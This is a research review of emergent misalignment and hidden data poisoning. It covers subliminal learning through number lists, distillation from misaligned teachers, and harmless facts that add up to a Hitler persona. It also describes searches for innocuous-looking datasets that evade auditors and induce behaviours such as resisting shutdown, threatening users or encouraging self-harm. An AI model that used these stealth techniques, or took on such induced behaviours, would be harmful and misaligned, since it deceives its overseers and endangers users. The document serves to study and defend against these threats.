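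Under the persona account, the evidence is in the text, so a reader who knew as much as the model and considered the whole dataset should be able to see the same implication. Most readers know less and don't consider the whole dataset. Someone without medical training, for instance, would miss the problem with the aspirin. An AI auditor has more of the relevant knowledge and can read more of the data, which may be why Ye and colleagues' auditor predicted side effects much better than human researchers did.

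The persona account gives a reason to expect a tradeoff between stealth and potency when the reader is very good, since data that implies a bad character to the model should imply one to that reader too. It gives much less reason to expect a tradeoff when the data only has to get past a lay reader or a filter that scores examples one at a time. The account also has some trouble explaining the results for unpopular aesthetic preferences, because a fondness for out-of-tune recorder music hardly suggests malice. Perhaps the model's pretraining text associates such tastes with contrarian or trolling characters, but that explanation is easy to produce after the fact.

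### The same content in another format

Format could explain why advice and code differ in potency. Li and colleagues tested this in August 2026 by rewriting datasets in a different format while trying to keep their content the same. They turned bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences into coding exercises, and insecure code into answers to people asking for programming advice. The rewritten versions induced 52.5% less misalignment than the originals, averaged across the models and datasets they tested.

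This relative reduction is too small to explain the whole gap between advice and code. Cutting the 19.8-point potency of medical advice in Kaczér and colleagues' 7B experiments by 52.5% leaves 9.4 points, still more than three times the 2.7 points for insecure code. This is only a rough estimate of how much format contributes, because it applies a result from one set of models to another.

Li and colleagues report that changing the format made the data less potent for every model and dataset, in both directions. Insecure code therefore became less potent when they recast it as advice. They conclude that the advice format makes data more potent because it resembles the test questions, but this can't be the whole explanation. If it were, the recast code should have become more potent.

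One possible reason is that the rewriting changed more than the format. In the original code, the assistant leaves a flaw in place without mentioning it. In Li and colleagues' printed sample of the advice version, the assistant points out the flaw and says that fixing it would be fussy. Open carelessness implies a different character from silent sabotage, so under the persona account we would expect a different effect. Rewriting might also weaken any dataset, for instance by making its answers more uniform. A useful control would be to rewrite medical advice by the same process, keeping it as medical advice, and see whether its potency falls.

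A format change that leaves the harmful content recognizable can halve potency, so two datasets that a harm filter treats alike may differ substantially in their effects. But no format in the experiment made harmful content both harder to recognize and more potent.

### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues propose a different explanation of emergent misalignment, based on how similar the test questions are to the training questions. They took 822 real chatbot prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. For each prompt, they recorded the model's internal activity before fine-tuning and measured its distance from the average activity on the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and scored its answers.

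The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. The original models showed almost no correlation (−0.07). These correlations use averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the model layer where the relation was strongest, so distance predicts individual answers less well than −0.73 suggests.

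The same idea helps explain why a teaching cue brings back misalignment in models fine-tuned on the teaching version of insecure code. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) studied a related technique, in which developers train the model with a prompt that explicitly asks for the bad behaviour, then remove the prompt after training. The prompts that most strongly revived the suppressed behaviour produced internal activity close to that of the training prompt. This similarity predicted their strength better than similarity of wording did.

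Distance can explain where misalignment appears once a dataset has caused it, but not why the dataset caused it. In Li and colleagues' main analysis, distance depends only on the prompts, so correct and incorrect answers to the same questions are equally far from any test question. Yet only the incorrect answers cause broad misalignment. Distance also can't explain why subtle data would be less potent than obvious data, since both versions use the same questions.

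When Li and colleagues paraphrased the test questions or appended random text to them, the answers changed considerably, but distance barely predicted how, with correlations from −0.23 to +0.07. A direction they fitted to the fine-tuned models' answers predicted these changes better, with correlations from +0.33 to +0.75.

Li and colleagues see their results as evidence against the persona account. They told four original models to act evil, or showed them eight examples of evil answers, and compared them with the same models fine-tuned on insecure code. Distance correlated with harmfulness at −0.75 in the fine-tuned models, at −0.08 in the models told to be evil, and at +0.43 in the models shown examples. They argue that if fine-tuning simply switched on a general evil persona, its effects should have looked more like those of the prompts.

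I think this comparison is less decisive than it appears, partly because the average of −0.08 combines correlations as different as −0.66 for one model and +0.69 for another.

An instruction to be evil is meant to apply to every question, whereas a model that learned a character from coding examples could show it more strongly in conversations that resemble coding.

A different experiment by Li and colleagues is harder to reconcile with a single shared persona. They fine-tuned one version of Olmo-3.1-32B on bad medical advice and another on insecure code, and found that the two models' misalignment directions were essentially unrelated (cosine similarity −0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. If both datasets had strengthened the same persona, removing either direction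 should have lowered the rate.

Wang and colleagues' version of the account allows for several characters. They found separate features for a toxic persona and for various kinds of sarcasm, and insecure code produced the most distinctive profile of misbehaviour among their datasets. Many personas are more plausible than a single evil one, but the account is then harder to test, because almost any pattern of misbehaviour could belong to some character. It is probably most sensible to combine the two accounts by saying that the answers determine which character the model learns and the questions determine where it appears.

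### Shared tasks matter more than shared subjects

Questions can be similar because they share a subject or because they ask the model to do the same thing. To separate the two, Askin and colleagues combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarizing). They fine-tuned a model on bad answers from each of the twelve combinations and tested it on all twelve.

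Misalignment spread more readily to a new subject than to a new task. A model fine-tuned on bad medical tutoring, for example, would tend to misbehave more when tutoring someone about finance than when summarizing a medical text. Misalignment transferred strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because both let the model tell the user what to do.

Askin and colleagues checked whether this depended on the meaning of the harmful answers by training a small model on an artificial language in which they could set the similarity of tasks and subjects directly. "Misaligned" meant only that the model gave an alternative answer designated in advance. Similarity of task again had a larger effect than similarity of subject. The pattern may therefore be a general feature of how the effects of fine-tuning spread, with no special connection to malice.

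The prompts also differed in how much room they left for a harmful answer. An open-ended question about a risky investment leaves far more room than a request to summarize a mathematical passage. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate how much room each prompt left, based on the prompt alone, and prompts with higher ratings drew more misaligned answers after fine-tuning.

Both findings support the suspicion that the standard questions favour advice data, because the questions set a task similar to the one in that data and leave plenty of room for harmful answers. A dataset of bad summaries might look weak on these questions and still do considerable damage in a product that summarizes documents. It would then look weak because of the choice of test, whether or not it was hard to detect.

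### Human-written answers and answer length

Language models wrote nearly all the data in these experiments, so some property of machine-written text may contribute to the effect. To test this, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed data written by people: vulnerable functions from public software, wrong solutions to mathematics problems, and defective question-and-answer pairs. Misalignment stayed below 1% among models that met the study's coherence limits.

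Models that exceeded those limits gave misaligned answers, but good human data had almost the same effect as bad. When GPT-4o rewrote the human answers, often with changes that were hard to notice, both incoherence and misalignment fell. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on text unlike the model's own writing disrupts the model, and that some of the resulting garbled answers happen to look malicious. They regard this as a different phenomenon from emergent misalignment.

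Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, got a different result with human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. They built one dataset from the most upvoted answer to each question and another from the most downvoted. Both datasets induced broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers induced more.

The upvoted answers are the benign twin here, so only the additional effect of the downvoted answers counts as potency from bad content. The effect that both datasets share may come from the disruption that Wang and colleagues describe, or from the blunt tone of some forum posts. The additional effect matters for stealth because real forum answers are about as natural as data can be, and nobody wrote these to misalign a model. But the votes are a visible signal of quality, and a filter that used them would have removed the more potent dataset.

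Length can also go unnoticed. *An Emergent Mirage* reports a length artefact in recovery from misalignment, but it doesn't show that length affects how strongly a dataset misaligns a model in the first place.

Differences in length could distort the comparison of subtle and obvious answers, because subtle errors often take more words. In one legal example from Wang and colleagues, the subtle answer is more than twice as long as the obvious one. Longer answers give the model more text to learn from, which might offset a weaker signal in each sentence. Paulo and colleagues found that an example's length was a poor predictor of its influence, so the problem is probably minor, but confirming that would require comparing answers of matched length.

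### Comparing datasets at equal in-domain learning

A dataset can have a weak broad effect because what the model learns from it doesn't generalise beyond the training subject, or because the model barely learned it at all. Zhang and colleagues found that broad misalignment usually increased as the loss on the training data fell, so better-learned data tends to look more potent. Similarly, Paulo and colleagues found that training on only the least influential fifth of a dataset's examples reduced bad behaviour within the training subject itself, from about 95% to just under 80%.

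Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regularity that could help separate the two. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or flattering answers, with many different training settings, and compared the rate of bad behaviour in the training subject with the rate in other subjects. The relation was close to a straight line after a probit transformation, which converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 16%, 50% and 84% become roughly −1, 0 and 1. In symbols,

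Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

where p_in is the rate in the training subject, p_out is the rate in another subject, Φ⁻¹ is the probit transformation, and α and β are the intercept and slope of the line.

Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the same line. For an invented dataset with α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, the line predicts that a model giving bad answers 16% of the time in the training subject will give them about 14% of the time elsewhere. The prediction rises to 31% when the rate in the training subject is 50%, and to 54% when it is 84%. The same data could therefore seem weak or highly potent depending only on how thoroughly the model learned it.

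The lines fit well within the data used to draw them, but they are less reliable for new models. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted the results of a model left out of the fit, the line explained a median of 67% of the variation for unsafe answers and 94% for flattery. Among models fine-tuned on extreme-sports advice and tested on medicine, OLMo-3-7B was an exception, with a slope of 0.16 compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the others. Updating only a model's later layers generally made the slope for unsafe answers shallower.

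Each line describes one pair of subjects, and Mukherjee and colleagues did not use the lines to rank datasets by potency. A fairly natural extension would be to compare two datasets at the same rate of bad behaviour in their own subjects and see which has the higher rate elsewhere. Kaczér and colleagues' results allow this comparison for insecure code and medical advice on Qwen2.5-7B, because the rates in their own subjects happened to be almost equal. With an assumed slope of 0.6, the medical model's rate of bad medical answers would have to fall from 51.7% to about 7% before its broad rate matched the code model's.

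The same method is harder to use for comparing subtle and obvious data. Matching the two on in-domain learning requires a judge that recognizes subtly wrong answers as reliably as obviously wrong ones. If the judge misses many of the subtle errors, it will underestimate how well the model has learned them, and the effects of subtle data will seem to spread further than they do at a given level of learning. Researchers could avoid this by checking answers against expert-written references, so that the measure of potency does not depend on how easy the errors are to detect.

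## Data with no readable harmful content

A reader who knows the subject can find the error in a subtly wrong answer, but some data that induces misalignment contains no errors. Each example is harmless by itself, so even a perfect harm filter would pass them all if it judged them one at a time. Some of this data still has a large effect on the model trained on it, so stealth does not always reduce potency. However, the effect is fragile and depends heavily on which model is trained.

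### How subliminal learning works

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment on subliminal learning. The researchers tell the teacher model in its system prompt that it loves cats, then ask it to do something unrelated, typically continue a list of three-digit numbers. A filter removes replies that contain anything except numbers and separators. The student is another copy of the same model, without the instruction about cats. The researchers fine-tune it on 10,000 of the remaining replies and ask it to name its favourite animal. When the experiment works, the student names cats much more often than before fine-tuning.

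Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They also showed that language models can't work out the animal by reading the numbers, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* notes.

A liking for cats has no logical connection to numbers, but the same network produces both. An instruction that changes the model's taste in animals also slightly changes how likely it is to write each number. Qureshi (2026), summarizing an interview with Owain Evans, who helped discover the effect, compares these slight changes to a fingerprint of the model. The student starts with the same weights as the teacher, so learning to reproduce the teacher's number patterns partly reproduces the change that caused them, including the liking for cats.

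*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traced this change to a single direction in the teacher's internal activity. When the researchers removed that direction while the teacher was writing numbers, students trained on the numbers acquired almost none of the trait. When they pushed the teacher along that direction instead of using the system prompt, its numbers passed on the trait.

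The pattern in the numbers can be very simple. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced every number in the data with a random draw from the distribution of first numbers in the teacher's lists. Training on the new lists produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in the small Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Chat models seem to depend on finer patterns, because *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers within each reply destroys the signal.

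### Why the student usually needs the teacher's model

If the trait passes through accidental links between animals and numbers, a model with different links should learn something else from the same lists, or nothing. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* therefore argues that teacher and student must start from the same weights for the trait to pass between them. Tang and colleagues tested this with versions of Pythia that differ in starting weights, pretraining data order, or both. For each teacher-student pairing, they counted how many students became more likely to name the target animal than every control student. The control students were trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher.

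| What the two Pythia models share | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the result in the last row is above chance, so a shared model isn't strictly necessary. But the median gain without one is tiny, and that median excludes the students that did not beat the controls.

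Misalignment drops just as steeply when the teacher and student are different models. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) passed number lists between Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. They gave each student the 10,000 lists predicted, from the student's own probabilities, to affect it most. Lists from a malicious Qwen teacher made a Qwen student give misaligned answers 45.2% of the time. In all six pairings of different models, the rate stayed below 1%.

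Ordinary prose transfers traits between different models more easily than numbers do. Tang and colleagues cite two teams that transferred preferences between model families through filtered text. One likely reason is that different models learn similar associations between words from the language itself, whereas a link between owls and the number 482 arises by chance in one model's weights.

### Misalignment compared with simple preferences

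A liking for owls is easy to test, but its transfer is little evidence of danger unless worse traits transfer too. Liu and colleagues tested both kinds of trait with number lists. On Qwen2.5-7B, lists from a malicious teacher raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 29.5%. Lists from animal-loving teachers raised the rate at which students named the teacher's favorite animal to between 6.5% (cats) and 48.1% (whales). The misalignment rate also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, compared with 5 to 30 points for the animals.

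The results for Llama-3.1-8B were very different. The malicious lists produced a rate of 0.63%, and four of the five animals stayed below 1%. Owls averaged 17.8%, with a standard deviation of 22.5 points, so a few runs probably account for most of that average. In the experiments with specially chosen lists, a Gemma student reached 29.3% for owls but only 8.2% for misalignment.

A 30% rate of naming an animal is not equivalent to a 30% rate of giving malicious answers, because these are different tests. Still, the results don't support the idea that only trivial preferences can be passed on through such data. The choice of model mattered more than the kind of trait the researchers tried to pass on.

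The Qwen result is also high compared with results for data with readable harm. On the same base model, Kaczér and colleagues measured 4.0% for insecure code and 19.8% for bad medical advice. Their questions, judge and training recipe were different, so the figures don't give a reliable ranking of the three datasets, but number lists are clearly not always among the least potent data.

At least one dataset is substantially potent even though an observer looking for harmful content would have almost no chance of detecting it. An observer judging naturalness would detect it more easily, since thousands of bare number lists look nothing like normal post-training data.

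A student can acquire something cruder than the teacher's attitude. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) examined how students trained only on numbers represent images. Training moved their representations of unrelated images closer to the teacher's trait, by a similar amount whether the teacher loved it, hated it or merely thought about it. Their text answers did reflect the attitude. Students of teachers that loved the colour crimson named it as their favourite 65% of the time, compared with 3% for students of teachers that hated it.

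### Why many attempts fail

Subliminal learning often fails even when teacher and student are copies of the same model. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* reports very little change in two Llama-3 students. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), the effect was nearly absent in one of three models and stronger for some traits than for others.

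Training settings can also determine whether a trait transfers. Most experiments on open models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The rank sets how many weights are added. Nief and colleagues found that a liking for cats transferred best to Qwen2.5-7B at rank 8 and a liking for eagles at rank 64, while a liking for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank. The effect faded at very high ranks and vanished when they trained all the model's weights, so they call subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA. That conclusion is probably too strong, because Tang and colleagues got transfer in Pythia while training all the weights.

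The measured effect also depends on the system prompt used in the test. Before fine-tuning, Nief and colleagues' Qwen model named wolves 8.9% of the time. They then trained it, using Qwen's default system prompt, on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model. Afterward, it named wolves 50.4% of the time when tested with the same system prompt, 19.9% with one that named ChatGPT instead, and 12.9% with no system prompt. A company that tested the model without its usual system prompt could easily conclude that the data had almost no effect.

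A failed transfer doesn't prove that the data is clean, either. SALVE, the method for recovering a dataset's hidden effect, identified the teacher's preferred animal even from lists that had barely changed the student. The same lists did pass on the preference when the Llama-3 students were trained differently, so they had contained the trait all along.

### Three ways to learn from a misaligned teacher

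Number lists are an artificial carrier. In practice, developers often train a model on a stronger model's answers to ordinary requests or have it imitate the stronger model's probabilities, a practice known as distillation. Askin and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, compared three such methods. They first fine-tuned a teacher model on bad answers to one task in one subject, such as medical advice. The student model started as a copy of the teacher before that fine-tuning and trained on harmless requests covering a wide range of other topics.

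In the simplest channel, the teacher answers the requests and the student trains on its text. Before training, a separate model removes any answer that looks even slightly misaligned or incoherent, using stricter thresholds than the final test. Off-policy distillation uses the same filtered answers, but the student also trains on the teacher's probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one) at each step. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and receives only the teacher's probability for each token the student chose, never any text by the teacher.

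The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over four teachers. The teachers gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model.

| Training channel | Who writes the answers | Misaligned answers after varied requests | Misaligned answers after mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the teacher's text | Teacher | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | Student | 67.2% | 24.5% |
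| Off-policy distillation | Teacher | 71.5% | 31.8% |

With varied requests, training on the text closed about two thirds of the gap between the original model and the teachers, while the two kinds of distillation closed about 80% and 85%. Off-policy distillation probably does better than training on the text because a full set of probabilities contains far more information about the teacher than the one token it wrote. Askin and colleagues suggest that on-policy distillation does well because the teacher corrects the student on the kind of text the student tends to produce.

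Deleting the student's misaligned answers during on-policy distillation, before the student could learn from them, did not lower the final misalignment rate. This filter removed 15% to 20% of the answers. The result suggests that on-policy distillation does more than reinforce the occasional bad answer that the student writes by itself.

Llama's resistance to number lists is also weak evidence that it resists text. Liu and colleagues could barely affect the model with malicious numbers, but the same model became misaligned more than half the time after training on filtered answers. The comparison is imperfect because a teacher that habitually gives bad advice may write answers that are slightly bad in ways the filter misses, so the student could be learning from subtle errors of the kind covered earlier.

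The mathematics problems are a cleaner test, because a correct solution leaves little room for bad advice. Training on the teacher's text still raised misalignment from 6.7% to 25.6%, but this was a much smaller rise than with varied requests, even though the mathematics set had more than six times as many examples. Part of the difference may come from task similarity, because the varied requests included both of the tasks in the test, advice and critique. Askin and colleagues found that task similarity also matters in ordinary emergent misalignment. On mathematics, on-policy distillation raised misalignment no more than training on the text did. Off-policy distillation raised it somewhat more, but the paper elsewhere gives its rate as 28.0%, so the difference may be small.

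Distillation also lets researchers change the text while keeping the same teacher. In one experiment with Qwen3-14B, Askin and colleagues used a teacher they had misaligned on medical tutoring. The student gave misaligned answers 52.8% of the time when the text was that teacher's own answers, and 51.7% when it came from a model misaligned on summarizing sports articles. When they used the sports model as the teacher instead, the rates fell to 12.8% and 16.4%. The student also misbehaved most on the tasks where its teacher did, whichever model had written the text. Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines where misalignment appears and the data determines how much of it transfers to the student.

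In an extreme case, off-policy distillation from a misaligned teacher used the mathematics collection's own reference solutions, which no misaligned model had written, and still produced a misalignment rate of 21.8%. The risk came entirely from the teacher's probabilities, so nobody could have detected it by reading the text, and screening in such cases has to cover the teacher. However, someone who can only supply text is limited to the channel that transferred the least misalignment in the main comparison.

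### Harmless facts about one person

Number lists work through accidental features of one model's weights. In experiments that Evans and colleagues call weird generalization, harmless data instead changes a model through its ordinary knowledge of the world. They fine-tuned a GPT model on 90 innocuous biographical facts, written as the assistant's answers to questions about its favourite soup, its favourite composer and so on. Each fact is true of many people, but together they fit Adolf Hitler. Evans told Qureshi that the team had carefully kept politics out of the data. The fine-tuned model still said its name was Hitler and expressed his political views.

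The misalignment was inconsistent. *Conditional misalignment* reports that, without a system prompt, these models identified as Hitler in 31% of cases and gave misaligned answers to the standard questions in 11%. With different system prompts, the misalignment rate ranged from 3% to 19%.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, doubt that such a model has adopted an identity. The model was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. They think it brings up Hitler and Nazi ideas in almost any context. This result is hard for the persona account to explain, since a model playing Hitler would not usually tell the user that they are Hitler. It matters less for potency, because a Nazi answer is just as bad for the user whether or not the model has a stable character.

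For stealth, the facts differ from number lists mainly in that a reader can understand them as a set. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* put the facts into a model's prompt without fine-tuning. Llama 3.3 70B began to adopt the identity abruptly at around six facts, and its answers to unrelated questions became less aligned as it did so. If a model can identify the person from six facts in a prompt, an AI auditor that sees the same facts and is asked whom they describe should presumably be able to do so too.

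If each of the six facts is true of one person in 20 and the facts are independent, only one person in 64 million fits all six. A filter that checks the facts one at a time cannot detect how rare the combination is. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) uses similar sets of 16 facts for 44 historical and fictional figures, and likewise notes that the persona emerges only from the facts together.

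Evans concedes that a human reader might also recognize Hitler from the list, but he points out that the person could be much more obscure and that his team got a similar effect with early US presidents. Identifying an obscure person would take very wide historical knowledge, which large language models have and most human reviewers lack. Such knowledge doesn't help with number lists, because the link between the numbers and the trait exists only inside a particular model.

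### How weak examples add up

A few dozen biographical facts are enough to change a model because each fact, though harmless on its own, is quite informative. A single list of numbers contains almost no evidence of a trait, but thousands of such examples can still change a model. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) offers a general account of how this happens.

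They start from an observation about language models' probabilities. If s is a system prompt, p a user's request and r a response, then roughly

log P(r | p, s) ≈ ⟨φ(s), ψ(p, r)⟩

where φ(s) is a vector representing the system prompt, ψ(p, r) is a vector representing the request and response together, and the brackets stand for their inner product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. A behaviour such as loving owls then corresponds to a direction v, the difference between φ for a system prompt that asks for the behaviour and φ for an empty one. Each training example i has a push along that direction:

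x_i = ⟨v, ψ(p_i, r_i)⟩

An example's push is positive if loving owls would make the example more likely, and negative if loving owls would make it less likely. Shetty, Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes with the same title, explain that fine-tuning should move the model roughly towards the sum of the example vectors, so its total movement towards owls depends on the sum of the pushes. Even an answer about tax returns will rarely have a push of exactly zero. If the small pushes in a dataset tend to have the same sign, their sum can be large enough to change the model's behaviour.

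An owl-loving teacher writes its number lists with a system prompt, so on average the lists are more likely with that prompt than without it. They therefore lean toward the owl preference without being selected for it. Liu and colleagues prove a version of this, in which the average push, measured on the teacher, is never negative and is positive whenever the system prompt changes what the teacher writes.

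A simplified calculation shows how the sum behaves. Suppose the examples push towards a behaviour by 0.02 on average, in units where the random variation from one example to the next has a standard deviation of 1. If the variation follows a bell curve, 50.8% of the examples push towards the behaviour and 49.2% push away from it, so reading any one of them reveals almost nothing. Over n examples the pushes add up to 0.02 × n, while independent random variation grows only with the square root of n. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

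0.02 × n / √n = 0.02 × √n

With 10,000 examples, this is 0.02 × 100 = 2. The combined push is twice as large as the noise.

| Number of examples | Ratio with an average push of 0.02 | Ratio with an average push of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2,500 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 1 |
| 40,000 | 4 | 2 |

Halving the push, which might make each example harder to detect, can be offset by using four times as many examples.

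The calculation assumes that the noise is independent, which probably overstates the ratio. Examples from one generator share quirks of style and format, so their noise partly points in the same direction. If the noise in any two examples had a correlation of 0.0001, the ratio for 10,000 examples would drop from 2 to about 1.4, and no number of examples could raise it above 2. The ratio also doesn't determine how often a model gives misaligned answers, because the same push can change behaviour by different amounts depending on the model and the training recipe.

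Liu and colleagues' measurements fit the general idea. They scored each number list by how much more likely the trait made it, then checked how well the scores predicted the student's movement towards the trait. The correlation was 0.05 to 0.27 for the effect of a single example and 0.77 to 0.85 for the accumulated effect of 200 training steps. Part of the increase comes from the method, because the second comparison used groups of examples with similar scores, and averaging over a group removes noise. But training on many examples does the same averaging, as the additive argument predicts.

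The argument also predicts that ordinary data that no teacher wrote can have hidden effects. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* reports that training on selected subsets of real preference data, which pairs each request with a better and a worse response, made models reply in a language absent from the subset or take on a different persona. The effects appeared across model architectures. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, a subset chosen to induce misalignment raised it in all five student models, including four unrelated to the model used to choose the data. Aden-Ali and colleagues caution that ordinary fine-tuning sets may work less well than preference data because their examples are less diverse.

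### Potency per example and potency per dataset

Potency, as defined at the start, is a property of a whole dataset under a recipe that fixes the number of examples. That number matters because, according to the additive argument, a few strong examples can be as potent as many weak ones. Paulo and colleagues misaligned a model with about 300 pieces of bad advice, while the usual experiments with number lists use 10,000. Bad advice therefore seems much more potent per example, even where a large enough set of number lists is as potent in total.

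If researchers compare datasets of equal size, stealthy data will tend to look weak, and the frontier of potency against detectability will be steep. If the person supplying the data can add more examples, the frontier may be much flatter, because more examples can make up for the weaker effect of each one.

It is less clear how well more data makes up for weaker examples in practice. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* found that going from 10,000 number lists to 100,000 increased the shift in students' image representations nearly sevenfold, from 0.81% to 5.44%, though the study did not measure misbehaviour. Askin and colleagues' results with mathematics problems give reason for caution. Each set raised misalignment above the original model's 6.7%, but per example the mathematics text raised it only about one seventeenth as much as the varied answers did. More examples help only if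 they carry enough of the trait in a form the student can learn.

More examples can also help an auditor. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1% of ordinary examples and flags 1.2% of the weak inducing ones. With 100 examples, the difference is too small to detect. With 10,000, the auditor expects about 100 flags from clean data, give or take about 10 by chance, and sees about 120. The excess is twice the noise, as the combined push was in the earlier calculation, and this ratio also grows with the square root of the number of examples.

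Adding examples therefore preserves stealth only against certain observers. A filter that judges each example alone and never counts its flags doesn't benefit from a larger sample. Neither does a harm filter applied to number lists, because it finds no harm in these or any other numbers and so has no excess to count. But an auditor who can detect even a faint trace of the trait, and who combines the evidence across the whole dataset, becomes harder to fool as the dataset grows.

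## Searches for data that is both effective and innocuous-looking

Ye and colleagues, at Transluce (which evaluates AI models) and the University of California, Berkeley, tried to create data that was both effective and innocuous-looking. Most published datasets were not designed to be both. Ye's team produced thousands of small datasets that change a model's behaviour, many of which read like ordinary training data. Most of the changes are slight, and the datasets whose effects are hardest to predict work less reliably on other models.

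### A testbed for predicting side effects

Developers usually discover the side effects of training data after training on it. Ye and colleagues cite a business-skills dataset that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, an effect discovered after the model's release. Predicting such effects from the data alone would require far more test cases than the few dozen known, so the researchers set out to generate them in bulk. Transluce's *Research* page dates the study to 4 November 2026 and lists a second report, on predicting the effects of fine-tuning, two days later.

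*Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (Thrush, Park and colleagues, 2026) had already shown that training data can be optimized for a chosen effect. It introduced dataset policy gradient, in which one model learns to write text that changes another model in a specified way. Training GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on one set of nearly 100,000 Wikipedia paraphrases left a scannable QR code in its weights. In a similar experiment, where the hidden pattern was the number 67, the paraphrases still looked normal.

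That method does not reward data for looking normal. When Thrush and colleagues set better performance in German or Spanish as the goal, the model writing the data began to paraphrase in that language, which any reader would notice. They warn that someone could use the technique for subtle data poisoning, but the QR code is only indirect evidence about misalignment because it is a pattern in a model's weights, not a behaviour.

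Ye and colleagues ran an automated search that optimized data for the strength of its effect, how natural it looked, and how hard the effect was to predict. To guard against judge errors, they then re-scored the results with stronger judge models that had not been used in the search.

### Elicitation, naturalness and surprisingness

Elicitation measures how strongly a fine-tuned model shows a target behaviour. Four of the eight behaviours concern safety: encouraging self-harm, treating drunk driving as acceptable, threatening the user and resisting shutdown. The other four are acting as if it were the nineteenth century, losing composure under criticism, preferring academic careers and siding with a superior alien civilization against humanity.

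Each behaviour has 75 to 96 test questions, designed so that an ordinary helpful answer scores zero. Most of the drunk-driving questions ask about commuting, road trips or evenings out without mentioning alcohol and driving together. The researchers dropped an earlier version, in which the questions asked for permission to drive after drinking, because a model that reassured users no matter what they asked would score well.

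The judge gives each answer 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, depending on how clearly it shows the behaviour, and the elicitation score is the average. A score of 0.1 on 80 questions could come from 8 blatant answers or 40 faint ones. Subtracting the original model's score gives something close to potency, but the result is a difference in average scores, so it can't be compared directly with the misalignment rates in other studies.

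Naturalness is the chess-style rating introduced earlier. The judge's individual choices between two datasets are unreliable. When it compared the same pair in both orders and chose one each time, its choice changed in 42% of cases. The ratings are steadier because each combines 16 comparisons.

The third measure, surprisingness, has two forms. In the multiple-choice form, three versions of GPT-5.6 each read the whole dataset and pick the behaviour it induces from the list of eight, and the score is the fraction that choose the wrong one. In the open-ended form, Claude Opus 4.8 suggests up to four side effects without a list, and a judge scores how well the best suggestion matches the target.

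The multiple-choice auditors had to name an effect for every dataset, because Ye and colleagues left out a "none of the above" option after auditors chose it too often in an early experiment. An auditor screening ordinary data would first have to determine whether there was an effect at all, so it would probably let through more of these datasets than the surprisingness scores suggest. The auditors were also given no harmless datasets, so the scores don't provide a false-alarm rate.

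### Thousands of datasets kept their effect

The search produced 9,119 candidates, and 6,575 of them (72%) still raised the target behaviour according to the held-out judge. The number of datasets per behaviour ranges from 517 for drunk driving to 1,279 for losing composure. The datasets are not near-copies of one another, except for those from one method that had a small pool of answers to draw from.

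Many of the datasets rate as natural as samples of real post-training data from Tulu 3. One consists of everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress. A model fine-tuned on it apologized repeatedly when criticized, which none of the three multiple-choice auditors had predicted.

Methods that optimized the data directly found natural and surprising datasets for all eight behaviours, while methods adapted from subliminal learning did best on the two preferences.

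All three auditors missed the target behaviour for 20% of the datasets. If they had guessed independently and at random, all three would have missed it for 67%, so they found useful evidence in many datasets. In the open-ended form, the auditor's best suggestion was a full match for 19% of datasets and no match for another 19%. The rest were partial or weak matches.

The 20% is probably somewhat too high, because an auditor who names a real side effect other than the target still counts as wrong. To estimate the size of this problem, Ye and colleagues retrained a model on each of 540 datasets from an expanded release, DSSE-1.1, and tested it for all 18 behaviours the release covers. Among the datasets that again induced their target, 96% also induced at least one other behaviour, and the average was four others.

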